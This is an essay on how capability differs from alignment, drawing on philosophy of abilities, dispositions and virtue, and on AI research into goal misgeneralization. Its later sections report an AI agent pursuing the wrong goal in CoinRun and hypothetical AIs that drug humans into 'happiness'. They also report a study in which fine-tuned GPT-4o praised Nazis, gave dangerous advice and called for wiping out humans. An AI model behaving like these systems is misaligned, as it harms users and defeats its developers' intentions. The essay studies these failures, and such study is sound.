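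One repair is to say that someone can do a thing if there is some "practically available" action that, if she tried it, would result in her doing the thing. As the encyclopedia notes, this leaves the theory incomplete, because "practically available" already depends on what a person is able to do. Dropping the talk of trying and calling abilities dispositions is not enough either, since Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that some of the old problems return.

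The definition can also be too strict. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was presumably still able to sink it. Romy Jaster proposes that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This seems right, and it is close to what "reliably" already means in the definition used here. But we can't determine which situations are relevant by inspecting the golfer.

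### A key, a door and a chess program

Suppose a company uses a flawless filter to stop a model's harmful text from reaching users. Harding and Sharadin think the model keeps its general ability to write such text but lacks the ability in that deployment. Philosophers make similar distinctions about people. A tennis player with no racket, miles from a court, still has a general ability to serve, but she isn't in a position to do it. Some philosophers also distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on her surroundings. An exact copy of a person, under the same laws of nature, would share all her narrow abilities but might lack some of her wide ones.

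So some capabilities may belong to a system alone, and we need to know whether the ones people care about are among them. Philosophers have long debated the parallel question for dispositions, which are standing tendencies such as the tendency of glass to break when struck. David Lewis, whose test of exact copies the first section used, held that exact copies have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. Under different laws, an exact copy of a fragile glass might bend and spring back when struck.

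Sydney Shoemaker offered an apparent counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses. His key is disposed to open his front door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses this disposition, although the key itself has not changed. Jennifer McKitrick used the example in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) to argue that some of a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings. Her other examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A city that is vulnerable to air attack stops being vulnerable if a defense system outside it begins to shoot down every enemy aircraft, even though the city's buildings have not changed.

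George Molnar replied that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, a disposition it keeps whatever happens to the door. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, goes further and claims that the key is still disposed to open Shoemaker's door, because it would do so if somebody put the old lock back. The key works because of its shape and hardness, which depend on the key alone. Park argues that an additional, extrinsic disposition would explain nothing about why the door opens, so there is no reason to believe in it.

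Park is probably right about which features of the key enable it to open a lock, but his claim that it can still open the door proves too much. A neighbor's key would also open Shoemaker's door if somebody fitted the neighbor's lock to it, so by this reasoning every key is disposed to open every door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with McKitrick and treats the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic as false. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis credits C. B. Martin with the observation that dispositions can come in pairs. The key is disposed to turn this kind of lock, the lock is disposed to yield to this kind of key, and the door opens as a result of both. On that view, we can credit the key alone with "opens locks of this type", but "opens Shoemaker's door" also depends on which lock is in the door.

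Capabilities can also be described in both ways. The chess program in the first section beat club players in nine games out of ten. If club players study for five years and come to win half their games against it, the program will have lost the capability to beat them even though its code hasn't changed. This is a mere Cambridge change, like the one the booking system underwent when Ana changed her mind. Molnar's reply applies here too, because the program and any copy of it can still beat anyone who plays at the old standard. Similarly, a program that could break into a bank's server may be unable to do so after the bank repairs the flaw, but it can still break into servers that have the flaw.

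### Learning about oatmeal

Those examples concern what a system can do to particular opponents or machines, but learned capabilities depend on the world in a more general way. As noted in the first section, no learner beats another on unseen cases when we average over all the ways the world might be. David Wolpert proved the original version of this no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with three days of breakfast. Each morning someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only what it was like on previous days. There are eight possible histories. Here are the mistakes three simple rules would make in each. All three guess "tasty" on the first day.

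| History | Always say "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Each of the 128 possible rules for this problem is always right in one history, makes one mistake in three, makes two mistakes in another three, and is always wrong in the remaining one. If the histories are equally likely, each rule is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

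The totals stop mattering once some histories are more likely than others. Suppose the cook makes one batch for all three days, which is as likely to be good as bad. Then only TTT and NNN can occur, and "same as yesterday" averages half a mistake while "opposite of yesterday" averages two and a half. If the cook instead alternates a good recipe with a bad one, only TNT and NTN can occur, and the two rules swap averages. The rules haven't changed, so we can't say which one learns better until we know something about the cook.

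Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this as a formula that combines two lists. In a simplified form, it is:

$$\mathrm{score}(L) = \sum_{f} P(f)\,\mathrm{score}(L, f)$$

Here *L* is the learner, each *f* is one way the world might be, and *P*(*f*) is the probability that the world is that way. The scores describe only the learner, and the probabilities only the world. Performance depends on how well the two match, and Wolpert calls a good match "aligned". So he described capability as a relation between the learner and the world, using the word that is supposed to contrast with capability.

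People disagree about how much the theorem proves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to treat all possible worlds as equally likely, and note that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every breakfast history is equally likely, two tasty mornings tell us nothing about the third. Wolpert doesn't recommend the assumption either, and uses it only as a mathematical tool. But he points out that rejecting it doesn't tell us which learner to use. For example, neither of the two cooks makes every history equally likely, yet they favor opposite rules.

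Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the common practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. Averaged over all possible worlds, a scientist who always chose the method that did worst on that data would do as well as one who chose the best. Hardly anyone would choose the worst, and the reason must be some belief about what our world is like, though Wolpert says that belief is quite difficult to express mathematically.

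A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with a rule that matches the known values at 4, 8 and 11. If the rule came from a very large set of candidates, matching those three values gives no confidence that it will be right at 0. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a single bias, towards simplicity, can work in all the problem areas that interest us, because these have some structure. Wolpert objects that such arguments assume a particular distribution over problems and then show that some learners do well under it.

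Both sides could be right. If the world is full of simple patterns, a preference for them serves a learner well, but its success still depends on the world. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses this explanation and another, that some of the simplicity comes from how people classify things and collect data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a different approach, noting that many standard methods take a set of candidate patterns as an input alongside the data. We can fairly ask such a method to do as well as possible relative to that set. This justifies the method, but somebody still has to choose a set that suits the problem.

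Capability is therefore more like weight than height. A suitcase's weight depends on where it is, but people can ignore this because everyone they know lives on the same planet. Similarly, people can leave the world out of most statements about capability because the systems they compare all operate in the same one.

### Who settles whether it worked

For some tasks, success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A sum is right or wrong, and a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. People invented the rules of chess and the formal language, and they choose which theorems to prove, but their later wishes don't affect whether a move is checkmate or a proof is valid.

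For other tasks, the success condition refers to one or more people. Harding and Sharadin call some capabilities "benchmark-resistant", meaning that no test written in advance and independent of the researcher would suit them. Their examples include writing beautiful poetry and organizing a particular user's calendar. If that user comes to prefer afternoon meetings, a program that always fills her mornings can no longer organize her calendar well, although the program hasn't changed. So for these tasks, capability is relative to a person, as alignment is.

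| Capability | What settles success | How the system could lose it while staying the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Arithmetic | It couldn't |
| Proving theorems in a given formal language | A proof checker | It couldn't, if the rules of the language stay the same |
| Beating club players at chess | The games | The players improve |
| Breaking into a certain bank's server | The server | The bank repairs the flaw |
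| Writing poems that Ana finds beautiful | Ana | Her taste changes |
| Planning trips that satisfy Ana | Ana | She comes to want faster trips |

Success at many tasks depends partly on facts that are the same for everyone and partly on the person the work is for. An itinerary that lists a nonexistent train fails for everyone, but whether one with real trains is satisfactory depends on the traveler. Software may pass all its tests and still be unpleasant to use. Even after a proof has been checked, a mathematician has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem she had in mind.

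We could try to keep people out of the definition by redescribing the task. Instead of saying that a program "can satisfy Ana", we could say that it can find the cheapest trip, the fastest trip or the one with the fewest changes, whichever someone asks for. This is like saying that the key opens locks of a certain type, and it is often the more useful description. But it works only where we can state what the person wants without referring to her. We can do this easily for cheap trips, but nobody has yet done it for beautiful poems.

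### The differences that remain

Capability and alignment both depend on how a system relates to things outside it, so the difference between them can't be that capability belongs to the system alone and alignment doesn't. They still differ in other ways.

Alignment always involves a principal's wishes, while only some capabilities do. Ana and Ben want different trips, and Ana may want something else when she changes jobs, but 23 + 34 is always 57 for both of them. For capabilities like arithmetic, the right answer is the same for everyone and changes slowly or not at all. Writing a poem for someone or managing their calendar is different, because doing it well depends on what that person wants, as alignment does. Some people also argue that reality corrects a system's capability errors as it learns, but that is a separate claim about training and doesn't follow from the right answer being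 the same for everyone.

Capability also concerns what a system would achieve if it tried, whereas alignment concerns what it does try to do. One system can therefore be capable of achieving conflicting goals. A better booking program could find both the cheapest trip and the fastest, so it would be capable of satisfying either Ana or Ben every time. But when they travel together it can book only one trip, so it can't be fully aligned with both.

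Names for capabilities, such as "can add two-digit numbers" or "can beat club players", usually make it fairly clear what counts as success, but "aligned" leaves out whose wishes matter. This difference is more in the language than in the systems, and it disappears when someone calls one model simply "more capable" than another without naming the tasks. Two people can then disagree because one is thinking of mathematics and the other of conversation.

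Capability and alignment also differ in how much of a system's behavior has to go well, which matters for any claim that one generalizes further than the other. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. So a model that adds correctly only after a carefully worded prompt still has the capability to add. But alignment, as measured in the previous section, is an average over the cases the system will actually meet. A model that aims at what Ana wants only after such a prompt isn't much use to her, because she will usually type something else.

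Suppose a tester puts a model in an unfamiliar setting and tries 20 prompts on each of two tasks, adding numbers and following Ana's wishes. The pass mark is 90 percent. On both tasks, the model scores 95 percent with the best prompt and 60 percent on average. If the tester judges capability by the best prompt and alignment by the average, they will conclude that the model's capability has generalized and its alignment hasn't, even though the scores are the same on both tasks.

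## How does having a skill differ from having a motive?

If someone's capabilities are the things she would succeed at if she tried, then even a complete list of them isn't enough to predict what she will do. We also need to know her motives, meaning her standing tendencies to aim at some things and avoid others. Philosophers have compared skills with motives since ancient Greece, mostly by asking whether a virtue such as honesty is a kind of skill. If it is, a good motive might carry over to new situations much as a skill does.

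### A power for opposites

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates powers that involve reasoning from powers that don't. Heat doesn't involve reasoning, and it can only warm things. Skills do involve reasoning, and Aristotle holds that they can produce opposite effects because the same knowledge covers a thing and its absence. His example is medicine, which can cause disease as well as health. A doctor who knows which dose of a heart drug restores a normal rhythm will usually know which dose would stop the heart.

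Aristotle then argues that a skill can't bring anything about by itself. When a cold pan touches a hot stove, the pan has to get warmer. If medical skill worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to heal him and harm him at once, which is impossible. So something else must determine which effect occurs, and he says it is "desire or will". Once the doctor decisively wants one of the effects, and the patient is present and in a suitable condition, she will produce it. This is close to the "if it tried" definition that Harding and Sharadin apply to language models.

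The opposite effects a skill can produce needn't be equally easy to produce. Aristotle thinks that medicine concerns health by its nature and disease only incidentally. A good tennis player can easily lose on purpose, but a native French speaker who wants to pass for a beginner may have to practice making a beginner's mistakes.

A motive, unlike a skill, favors one result. A doctor's wish for her patient to live counts in favor of the healing dose and against the fatal one. Motives also differ from heat because they compete, so a person can have one and not act on it. The same doctor may want to go home early, or to please a relative who stands to inherit the patient's house.

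In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses "cleverness" for the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set herself. He praises it when the goal is noble and dismisses it as "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, or good judgment about how to live, requires both cleverness and good goals, so in his view nobody can be practically wise without being good.

### Mistakes on purpose

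Aristotle also gives a test for telling skills from virtues. In a skill, someone who makes a mistake willingly is preferable to someone who makes it unwillingly, while in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. Plato's *Lesser Hippias* shows why the difference matters. Socrates points out that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't run any faster. When he applies the same reasoning to justice, it seems to follow that a person who does wrong on purpose is better than one who does it by accident. Socrates doesn't want to accept this but can't find the mistake in the argument. Aristotle would answer that justice, unlike running, isn't that sort of ability.

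The British philosopher Philippa Foot took up the test of deliberate error in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978). A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to illustrate a point is no worse at spelling for it. If a pupil objects, she can reply that she did it deliberately, but someone accused of treating a customer unjustly can't use that defense. Foot concluded that a virtue is more than a capacity, because it has to engage the will.

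An accountant's wrong total shows both halves of the test:

| | She made a slip | She did it to hide a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill at adding | Counts against it | Doesn't count against it |
| Her honesty | Doesn't count against it | Counts against it |

Suppose she moves to a type of account she has never handled and gets 10 totals out of 100 wrong, two by accident and eight on purpose. She got 90 right out of the 92 she tried to get right, or 98 percent, so her skill has carried over very well. Her honesty hasn't, since she falsified eight totals. A fair test of her skill would leave out those eight, but a test of her honesty has to count them.

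Skills and motives also call for different evidence. *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (Stichter, 2015) discusses Gary Watson's argument that skill shows fully only in wholehearted performances. A tennis expert who can't be bothered today is still an expert, and she can prove it by playing properly tomorrow. But if she makes only a half-hearted attempt to be kind today, a better attempt tomorrow is unlikely to convince anyone that she is fully kind. This partly justifies judging a system's capability by its best performance and its alignment by its usual one, as the tester in the previous section did, but it is a mistake to treat the two scores as measures of the same thing.

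The contrast is less neat for courage. In a passage quoted in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), Foot accepts that a murderer can have the virtue of courage and use it for bad ends. She says courage isn't then operating as a virtue, just as a poison may not act as a poison on a particular occasion. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas would have disagreed. Ray notes in *A Fact about the Virtues* that Aquinas defended a definition of moral virtue as a good quality that nobody can use badly.

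The philosopher Robert Roberts thinks that some virtues are skills. He calls them virtues of will power and thinks they consist largely of techniques for managing one's own impulses. Like medical skill, courage can serve good or bad ends. It can help a person rescue a child or rob a bank. Honesty and kindness are different because they consist partly in what a person aims at. A list of admirable traits can therefore include some that are more like capabilities and others more like motives.

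### Learning to be honest

Even if a virtue involves more than a skill does, people may acquire it in a similar way. Aristotle said that we become builders by building and become just by doing just things. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter distinguishes three versions of the comparison. The weak version holds only that virtues have skills associated with them. The moderate version, which he attributes to Aristotle, holds that virtues and skills have a similar structure. The strong version, which Stichter defends, holds that virtues are skills.

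Julia Annas is the best-known recent defender of comparing virtue to a skill. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she likens virtue to everyday activities such as farming, building and playing the piano. Stichter reads her as holding that virtue is a skill, but Tanaka, in *On Virtues and Skills* (2024), reads her as holding that virtue resembles a skill without being one.

Annas thinks that a learner starts by following rules and models mechanically and comes to respond to the particulars of each situation. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, explains that Annas believes learners must understand what they are learning and must want to learn it, which she calls the "drive to aspire". For example, a child learns not to lie about a broken vase. Thirty years later she is a real estate agent, and a buyer hasn't asked about a damp wall hidden behind a bookcase. Nobody taught her about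 damp walls, but if she understood what was wrong with lying about the vase, she may realize that keeping quiet would mislead the buyer too. Telling the buyer would be a new action that comes from the same trait.

Stichter draws on psychological research into expertise, which finds that people usually stop improving once their performance is acceptable, however often they repeat the task. To get further they need "deliberate practice", which means working on specific things they can't yet do, looking for feedback and correcting their errors. Estimates of the practice needed to become an expert are often about ten years or 10,000 hours, and experts who stop practicing get worse. If virtue is similar, full virtue will be rare, and most people will be competent at morality the way most drivers are competent at driving.

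Moral life may be a poor place to practice, however. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, a discussion of his 2018 book, points out that people learn skills best when feedback is quick, clear and accurate. Learning to drive a car is therefore easier than learning to pilot a barge, and becoming an expert at picking stocks is close to impossible. Someone may wait decades to find out whether a moral decision was right, or hear contradictory verdicts on it. People who protest for a just cause may be pepper-sprayed. Even if Stichter's model is correct, it may imply that some of the most important virtues are extremely hard to acquire.

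The most common objection to the model is that skills, unlike virtues, don't require any particular motive. A surgeon can operate superbly even if she cares only about getting rich. A chess player who loses on purpose is no worse at chess, but someone who sometimes chooses to be cruel is less kind.

Stichter replies that nobody becomes an expert without strong and lasting motivation. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A boy might practice chess for ten years to please his father and then use what he has learned to win bets. He needed some motive to learn, but the skill can serve other motives just as well.

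Stichter's other reply is better. He suggests judging the performer instead of the performance. A doctor who skillfully carries out an unnecessary operation because she wants the fee is a bad doctor. So we do sometimes expect skilled people to be committed to the purpose of what they do, much as we expect a kind person to care about others.

Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, thinks that a chess player who wins when there is a prize, and secretly loses whenever losing pays better, is still a genuine expert. He also mentions the tennis champion Andre Agassi, whose memoir describes hating tennis and losing at least one match on purpose because he was afraid his wig would fall off. Woodcock thinks this makes Agassi's skill more impressive. He suspects that when we judge such performers, we are expressing a preference for people who have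 integrity as well as skill.

Woodcock seems to be right about this. "Good doctor" describes how well someone fills a role that includes wanting patients to recover, while "good at surgery" describes only the skill. Stichter's examples show that ordinary praise often covers both skill and motive, but not that the skill contains the motive.

Stichter accepts that virtue requires practical wisdom, which other skills do not. A virtuous person has to judge which aims are worth pursuing, whereas an expert chess player aims to win and never has to ask whether chess deserves a place in a good life. Woodcock doubts that the line is always so clear, since mountaineers argue about whether to use bottled oxygen, and some great musicians have questioned the point of making music at all. According to Tanaka, Annas agrees that virtue requires practical wisdom, but she goes further than Stichter by defining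 virtue as a character trait, which neither of them takes a skill to be. So both Stichter and Annas think a very skilled person could still lack something that virtue requires. The missing element concerns what the person cares about and aims at.

### How far skills travel

Skills often carry over to new situations less than people expect, so virtue may not carry over well even if it is like a skill. Psychologists call this carrying over "transfer" and have studied it for more than a century.

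In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a popular belief among teachers that studying subjects such as Latin trains the mind in general. In one experiment, people practiced estimating the areas of rectangles until they had clearly improved. Their estimates for larger rectangles and for other shapes improved much less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". Learning to add helps with long multiplication, for instance, because long multiplication includes adding.

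Later psychologists criticized the idea for leaving it unclear what an element is. In 1908 Charles Judd reported an experiment in which boys threw darts at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when he changed the depth, which suggests that understanding a general principle helps. In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson revived the theory by treating the steps of a mental procedure, rather than the task's outward features, as the elements. Psychologists still argue about how rare transfer between very different tasks is, but generally agree that it is much harder to get than transfer between similar ones. Stichter likewise says that experts do best in fairly familiar situations, although they still cope better than novices in strange ones.

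Motives also seem to carry over poorly from one setting to another. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. They found that a child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another, though later analyses of their data found a modest general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty. More recent studies claimed that trivial details, such as whether people were holding a hot or iced coffee, affected how kindly they treated others. *Comments on Stichter’s The Skillfulness of Virtue* reports that almost all of those findings failed to replicate, but it takes seriously the evidence that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others nearby do nothing.

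### Honest to everyone, aligned with someone

A motive can therefore extend to new cases, as a skill can, and it can also stop short. When a skilled person tries and fails in a new case, she has reached a limit of her skill. But someone with a good motive can fail because she lacks knowledge or because she wants something else more. If the real estate agent says nothing about the damp wall, she may not have realized that the buyer would be misled. Then she needs to know more, and her honesty may be intact. Or she may have realized it and wanted the commission more, in which case teaching her more about damp walls won't help and might make her better at hiding them. Christiano's definition of alignment fits this distinction, since it concerns what a system is trying to do and not how much it knows.

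People can have different motives for years without anyone noticing. According to the discussion of Stichter's book, a skilled doctor who cares only about profit is more likely than others to misuse her skill if circumstances change. As long as healing patients is the best way to get rich, she may treat them just as a devoted doctor would. If an insurer starts paying well for unnecessary operations, the two doctors will behave differently, even though they have the same skills.

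The description of these motives so far hasn't depended on a principal. Roughly, an honest person doesn't try to make others believe what she thinks is false. This mentions other people, but no one in particular, and an exact copy of the agent would be just as honest in another agency. People disagree about the details, such as whether a surprise party involves dishonesty, so someone has to define the standard. But once they have, a client can't make the agent less honest by wanting something different.

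"Aligned with Ana" doesn't work like that, as the booking system showed. Suppose Ana is selling the house and at first wants buyers to know about the damp, but next month needs money urgently and would prefer the agent to keep quiet. If the agent tells the next buyer anyway, the agent has stayed honest in a new and harder case but is no longer aligned with Ana on this matter.

Loyalty to Ana is the motive closest to alignment with her. A completely loyal agent would have told buyers about the damp while Ana wanted them to know, and hidden it once she didn't. So an agent can't be both unconditionally honest and unconditionally loyal to Ana, unless Ana never wants anyone deceived.

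## What carries over to new situations when training gives a system a goal?

The records of the two doctors in the previous section looked the same until an insurer started paying for unnecessary operations. Developers can face the same problem with an AI system. If several goals would have led to the same behavior in training, the system may have acquired any of them, and the developers may not find out which until it encounters a situation where those goals would lead to different behavior.

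### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. A computer generates a large variety of levels, so a player can't do well by memorizing a few sequences of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

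After training, the player competently reached the end of levels like these. The researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels. The player still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

A player that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a player trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline player got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained player's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained player's result was mostly the kind of coincidental success that Harding and Sharadin exclude from capability, though without the baseline it would have looked like a modest ability to find coins.

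When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the player went for it much more often in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that a player trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the frequency of the unusual levels matters. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000. A player that always runs to the end misses the coin in the other level and averages 9.99 points, while a player that seeks the coin averages 10. Training that maximizes the average therefore barely favors the coin-seeker.

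Its proposed remedy relies on "regret", the gap between the reward a player gets in a level and the most it could have got there. Training for "minimax regret" tries to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible. The runner has a regret of 10 in the unusual level, however rare that level is, and the coin-seeker has none. The paper includes a proof that coming close to this target protects against learning the wrong goal. But developers still have to think of levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and reward the right behavior there.

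### Two objectives

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two objectives. The *intended objective* is the reward that the developers trained the system to earn. The *behavioral objective* is the reward that the system appears to be pursuing, judging by what it does. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new environment acts capably but earns little of the intended reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different one. In CoinRun, the intended objective is reaching the coin, and the behavioral objective is something like moving right. Getting stuck behind an obstacle would have been a failure of capability instead.

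To make "appears to pursue" exact, they compare two explanations of the path a system takes, which they write as τ. One explanation is that the system is an agent pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is a device that follows a rule without any goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the goals or rules that the system might have. A system then misgeneralizes if

$$\text{its test reward is low, and } \; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau) \text{ on average.}$$

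The researchers tested this on a small grid where a system must move to a target square. The last column of the table gives the probability that the system is an agent.

| What the researchers changed | What the system did | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Walked to the target | 0.9999 |
| The target or the starting square | Walked to the target wherever it was | 0.9999 |
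| The target | Walked to where the target used to be | 0.9999 |
| The starting square | Got stuck | 0.0674 |

The calculation correctly identifies the system that got stuck. But it gives the same score to the system that found the new target and the one that went to the old target, because both were clearly pursuing a target. They differ only in reward, which the developers chose. The definition therefore combines a fact about the system's behavior, that it is pursuing something, with a comparison to what its developers intended.

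It can be hard to establish even what a system has learned. The CoinRun player might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The player reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, so "go right" was the better description. But the program also had a part called the critic, which estimates future reward and is used in training to improve the player's moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, even though the part that chose the moves kept going past it. Neither part was directed at the coin.

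In another experiment, they trained a player to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the developer had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behavior would have been correct. It is unclear whether anything went wrong, because the training did not distinguish between these goals and the developer could choose either one afterwards without changing the player.

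Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study how goals extend to new situations, whether or not the resulting behavior is wanted. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and later trained most of them to reach a second object. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in a color or shape that no agent had trained on.

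The players had trained to reach one object at a time, so they might have chosen between two of them erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each player and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's score is one point higher than B's, for example, the player should choose A about 73 percent of the time. Scores worked out from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. The players therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects nobody had asked them to choose between.

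These preferences depended on the whole course of training. A player trained to seek one object and then another kept some of its earlier preference, and reversing the order could change the final preferences a lot. Shape usually mattered more than color, but the player in the earlier maze had favored color, so it is probably unsafe to assume that every program will extend its goals in the same way. Brown and Young also found that a model with only a few variables could predict much of this from the training history. They did this without saying which preferences were correct, and for most of the pairs it is hard to see what could have made one correct.

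### Whose mistake is a misgeneralization?

Soares, who predicted the "sharp left turn", objected to the term "misgeneralization" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He describes two imaginary AIs that tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training. One of them cares about making people happy, but its idea of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never cared about happiness. Its good behavior came from a balance of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, and that balance shifts when it becomes more capable.

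Soares thinks developers would need different solutions for these cases. They would have to correct the first AI's concept of happiness, but get the other AI to care about a single concept in the first place. He finds the word "misgeneralization" misleading for both, and more so for the AI with mixed goals. He draws a comparison with primates that become clever enough to invent condoms. The primates never had the idea of spreading their genes, so they didn't generalize it wrongly.

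The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Soares was treating generalization as a mental act that an agent can perform badly. Byrnes uses the word more neutrally, to mean whatever determines how an agent acts in new situations after being rewarded in others. He takes the "mis" in "misgeneralization" to reflect the programmer's point of view, not the agent's.

Another commenter agreed with this analysis but thought the word still suggested that there is a natural, correct way to generalize. The commenter proposed "malgeneralization", meaning an outcome that somebody didn't like, but worried that people would read it as "malicious generalization". Byrnes answered that programmers often say "my software did the wrong thing", and everyone understands that they mean wrong compared with what they intended. The commenter accepted that "misgeneralize" could work like "misbehave", but still doubted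 that it helped people think clearly.

Byrnes seems to be right about what the word can mean. On his reading, its meaning depends on whose plan counts, as the meaning of "aligned" does on the two-place analysis. This causes no trouble when there is a plan and everybody knows whose it is, as in CoinRun. But a programmer's plan usually covers only the cases she has thought of. In the example of the maze with the yellow gem, the developer may not have had any view about gems, in which case the player can't have got anything wrong.

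A co-author of the CoinRun paper disagreed with Soares about what counts as misgeneralization. If developers reward an AI for making people happy and it makes them happy with heroin, the AI is doing well by the standard it trained on. The co-author would call this misspecification, meaning that the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and would reserve "misgeneralization" for the AI with mixed goals. The co-author also called the paper's own definition "flawed in many ways" but didn't know of a better one. An agent's inner goal may concern parts of the world that the reward function doesn't cover, and it is "sketchy" to apply a reward function outside the situations it was made for.

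CoinRun's reward is a line of code that rewards touching the coin wherever it is, so applying it to a new level is easy. A reward based on people's ratings of jokes and flowers doesn't settle how to rate a cell full of opiates. Another commenter pointed out that the AI did what it was trained to do if the people in the cells are happy, but not otherwise. So we may not be able to choose between "misspecification" and "misgeneralization" until somebody decides what the reward should have meant.

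Another defense of the term was that it describes only the system's behavior, not any goal inside it. Before the coin moved, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right" both predicted everything the player did, but afterwards only the second did. On this view, the failure was partly in the observers' description, just as "it detects cows" stops being accurate when a detector that relies on grass is shown a cow on sand.

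The player had acquired a lasting tendency to run right while avoiding obstacles. This tendency carried over to the new levels about as well as any skill could, and an exact copy of the player would have shown it too. But in those levels the tendency no longer matched what the designers wanted. If they had wanted a player that finishes every level, they could have reported the same test as a success.

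Some bad behavior in new situations doesn't fit this description. Soares mentions an AI whose goals change drastically as it reflects on them and modifies itself. The goals it had in training would then have failed to carry over, no matter who was judging.

### The same code, with and without a request

The goals in these games are simple, and the players can't do much harm. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more disturbing effect in language models, which they called "emergent misalignment". *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The 6,000 examples showed an assistant answering ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user.

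The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that humans should be wiped out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the rates from the original study. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked.

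The control experiments are even more interesting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three sets of training data.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming help | Code with security flaws | Yes |
| Secure | The same programming help | Secure code | No |
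| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code as in the insecure set | No |

The insecure and educational sets contained identical assistant answers and differed only in whether the user wanted the flaws. In the educational set, the user asked for a flawed program, as a student might in order to study it. In the insecure set, the user received the same program without knowing about the flaws, like a customer whose trust has been betrayed. Of the two models, only the one trained on the insecure set became broadly misaligned.

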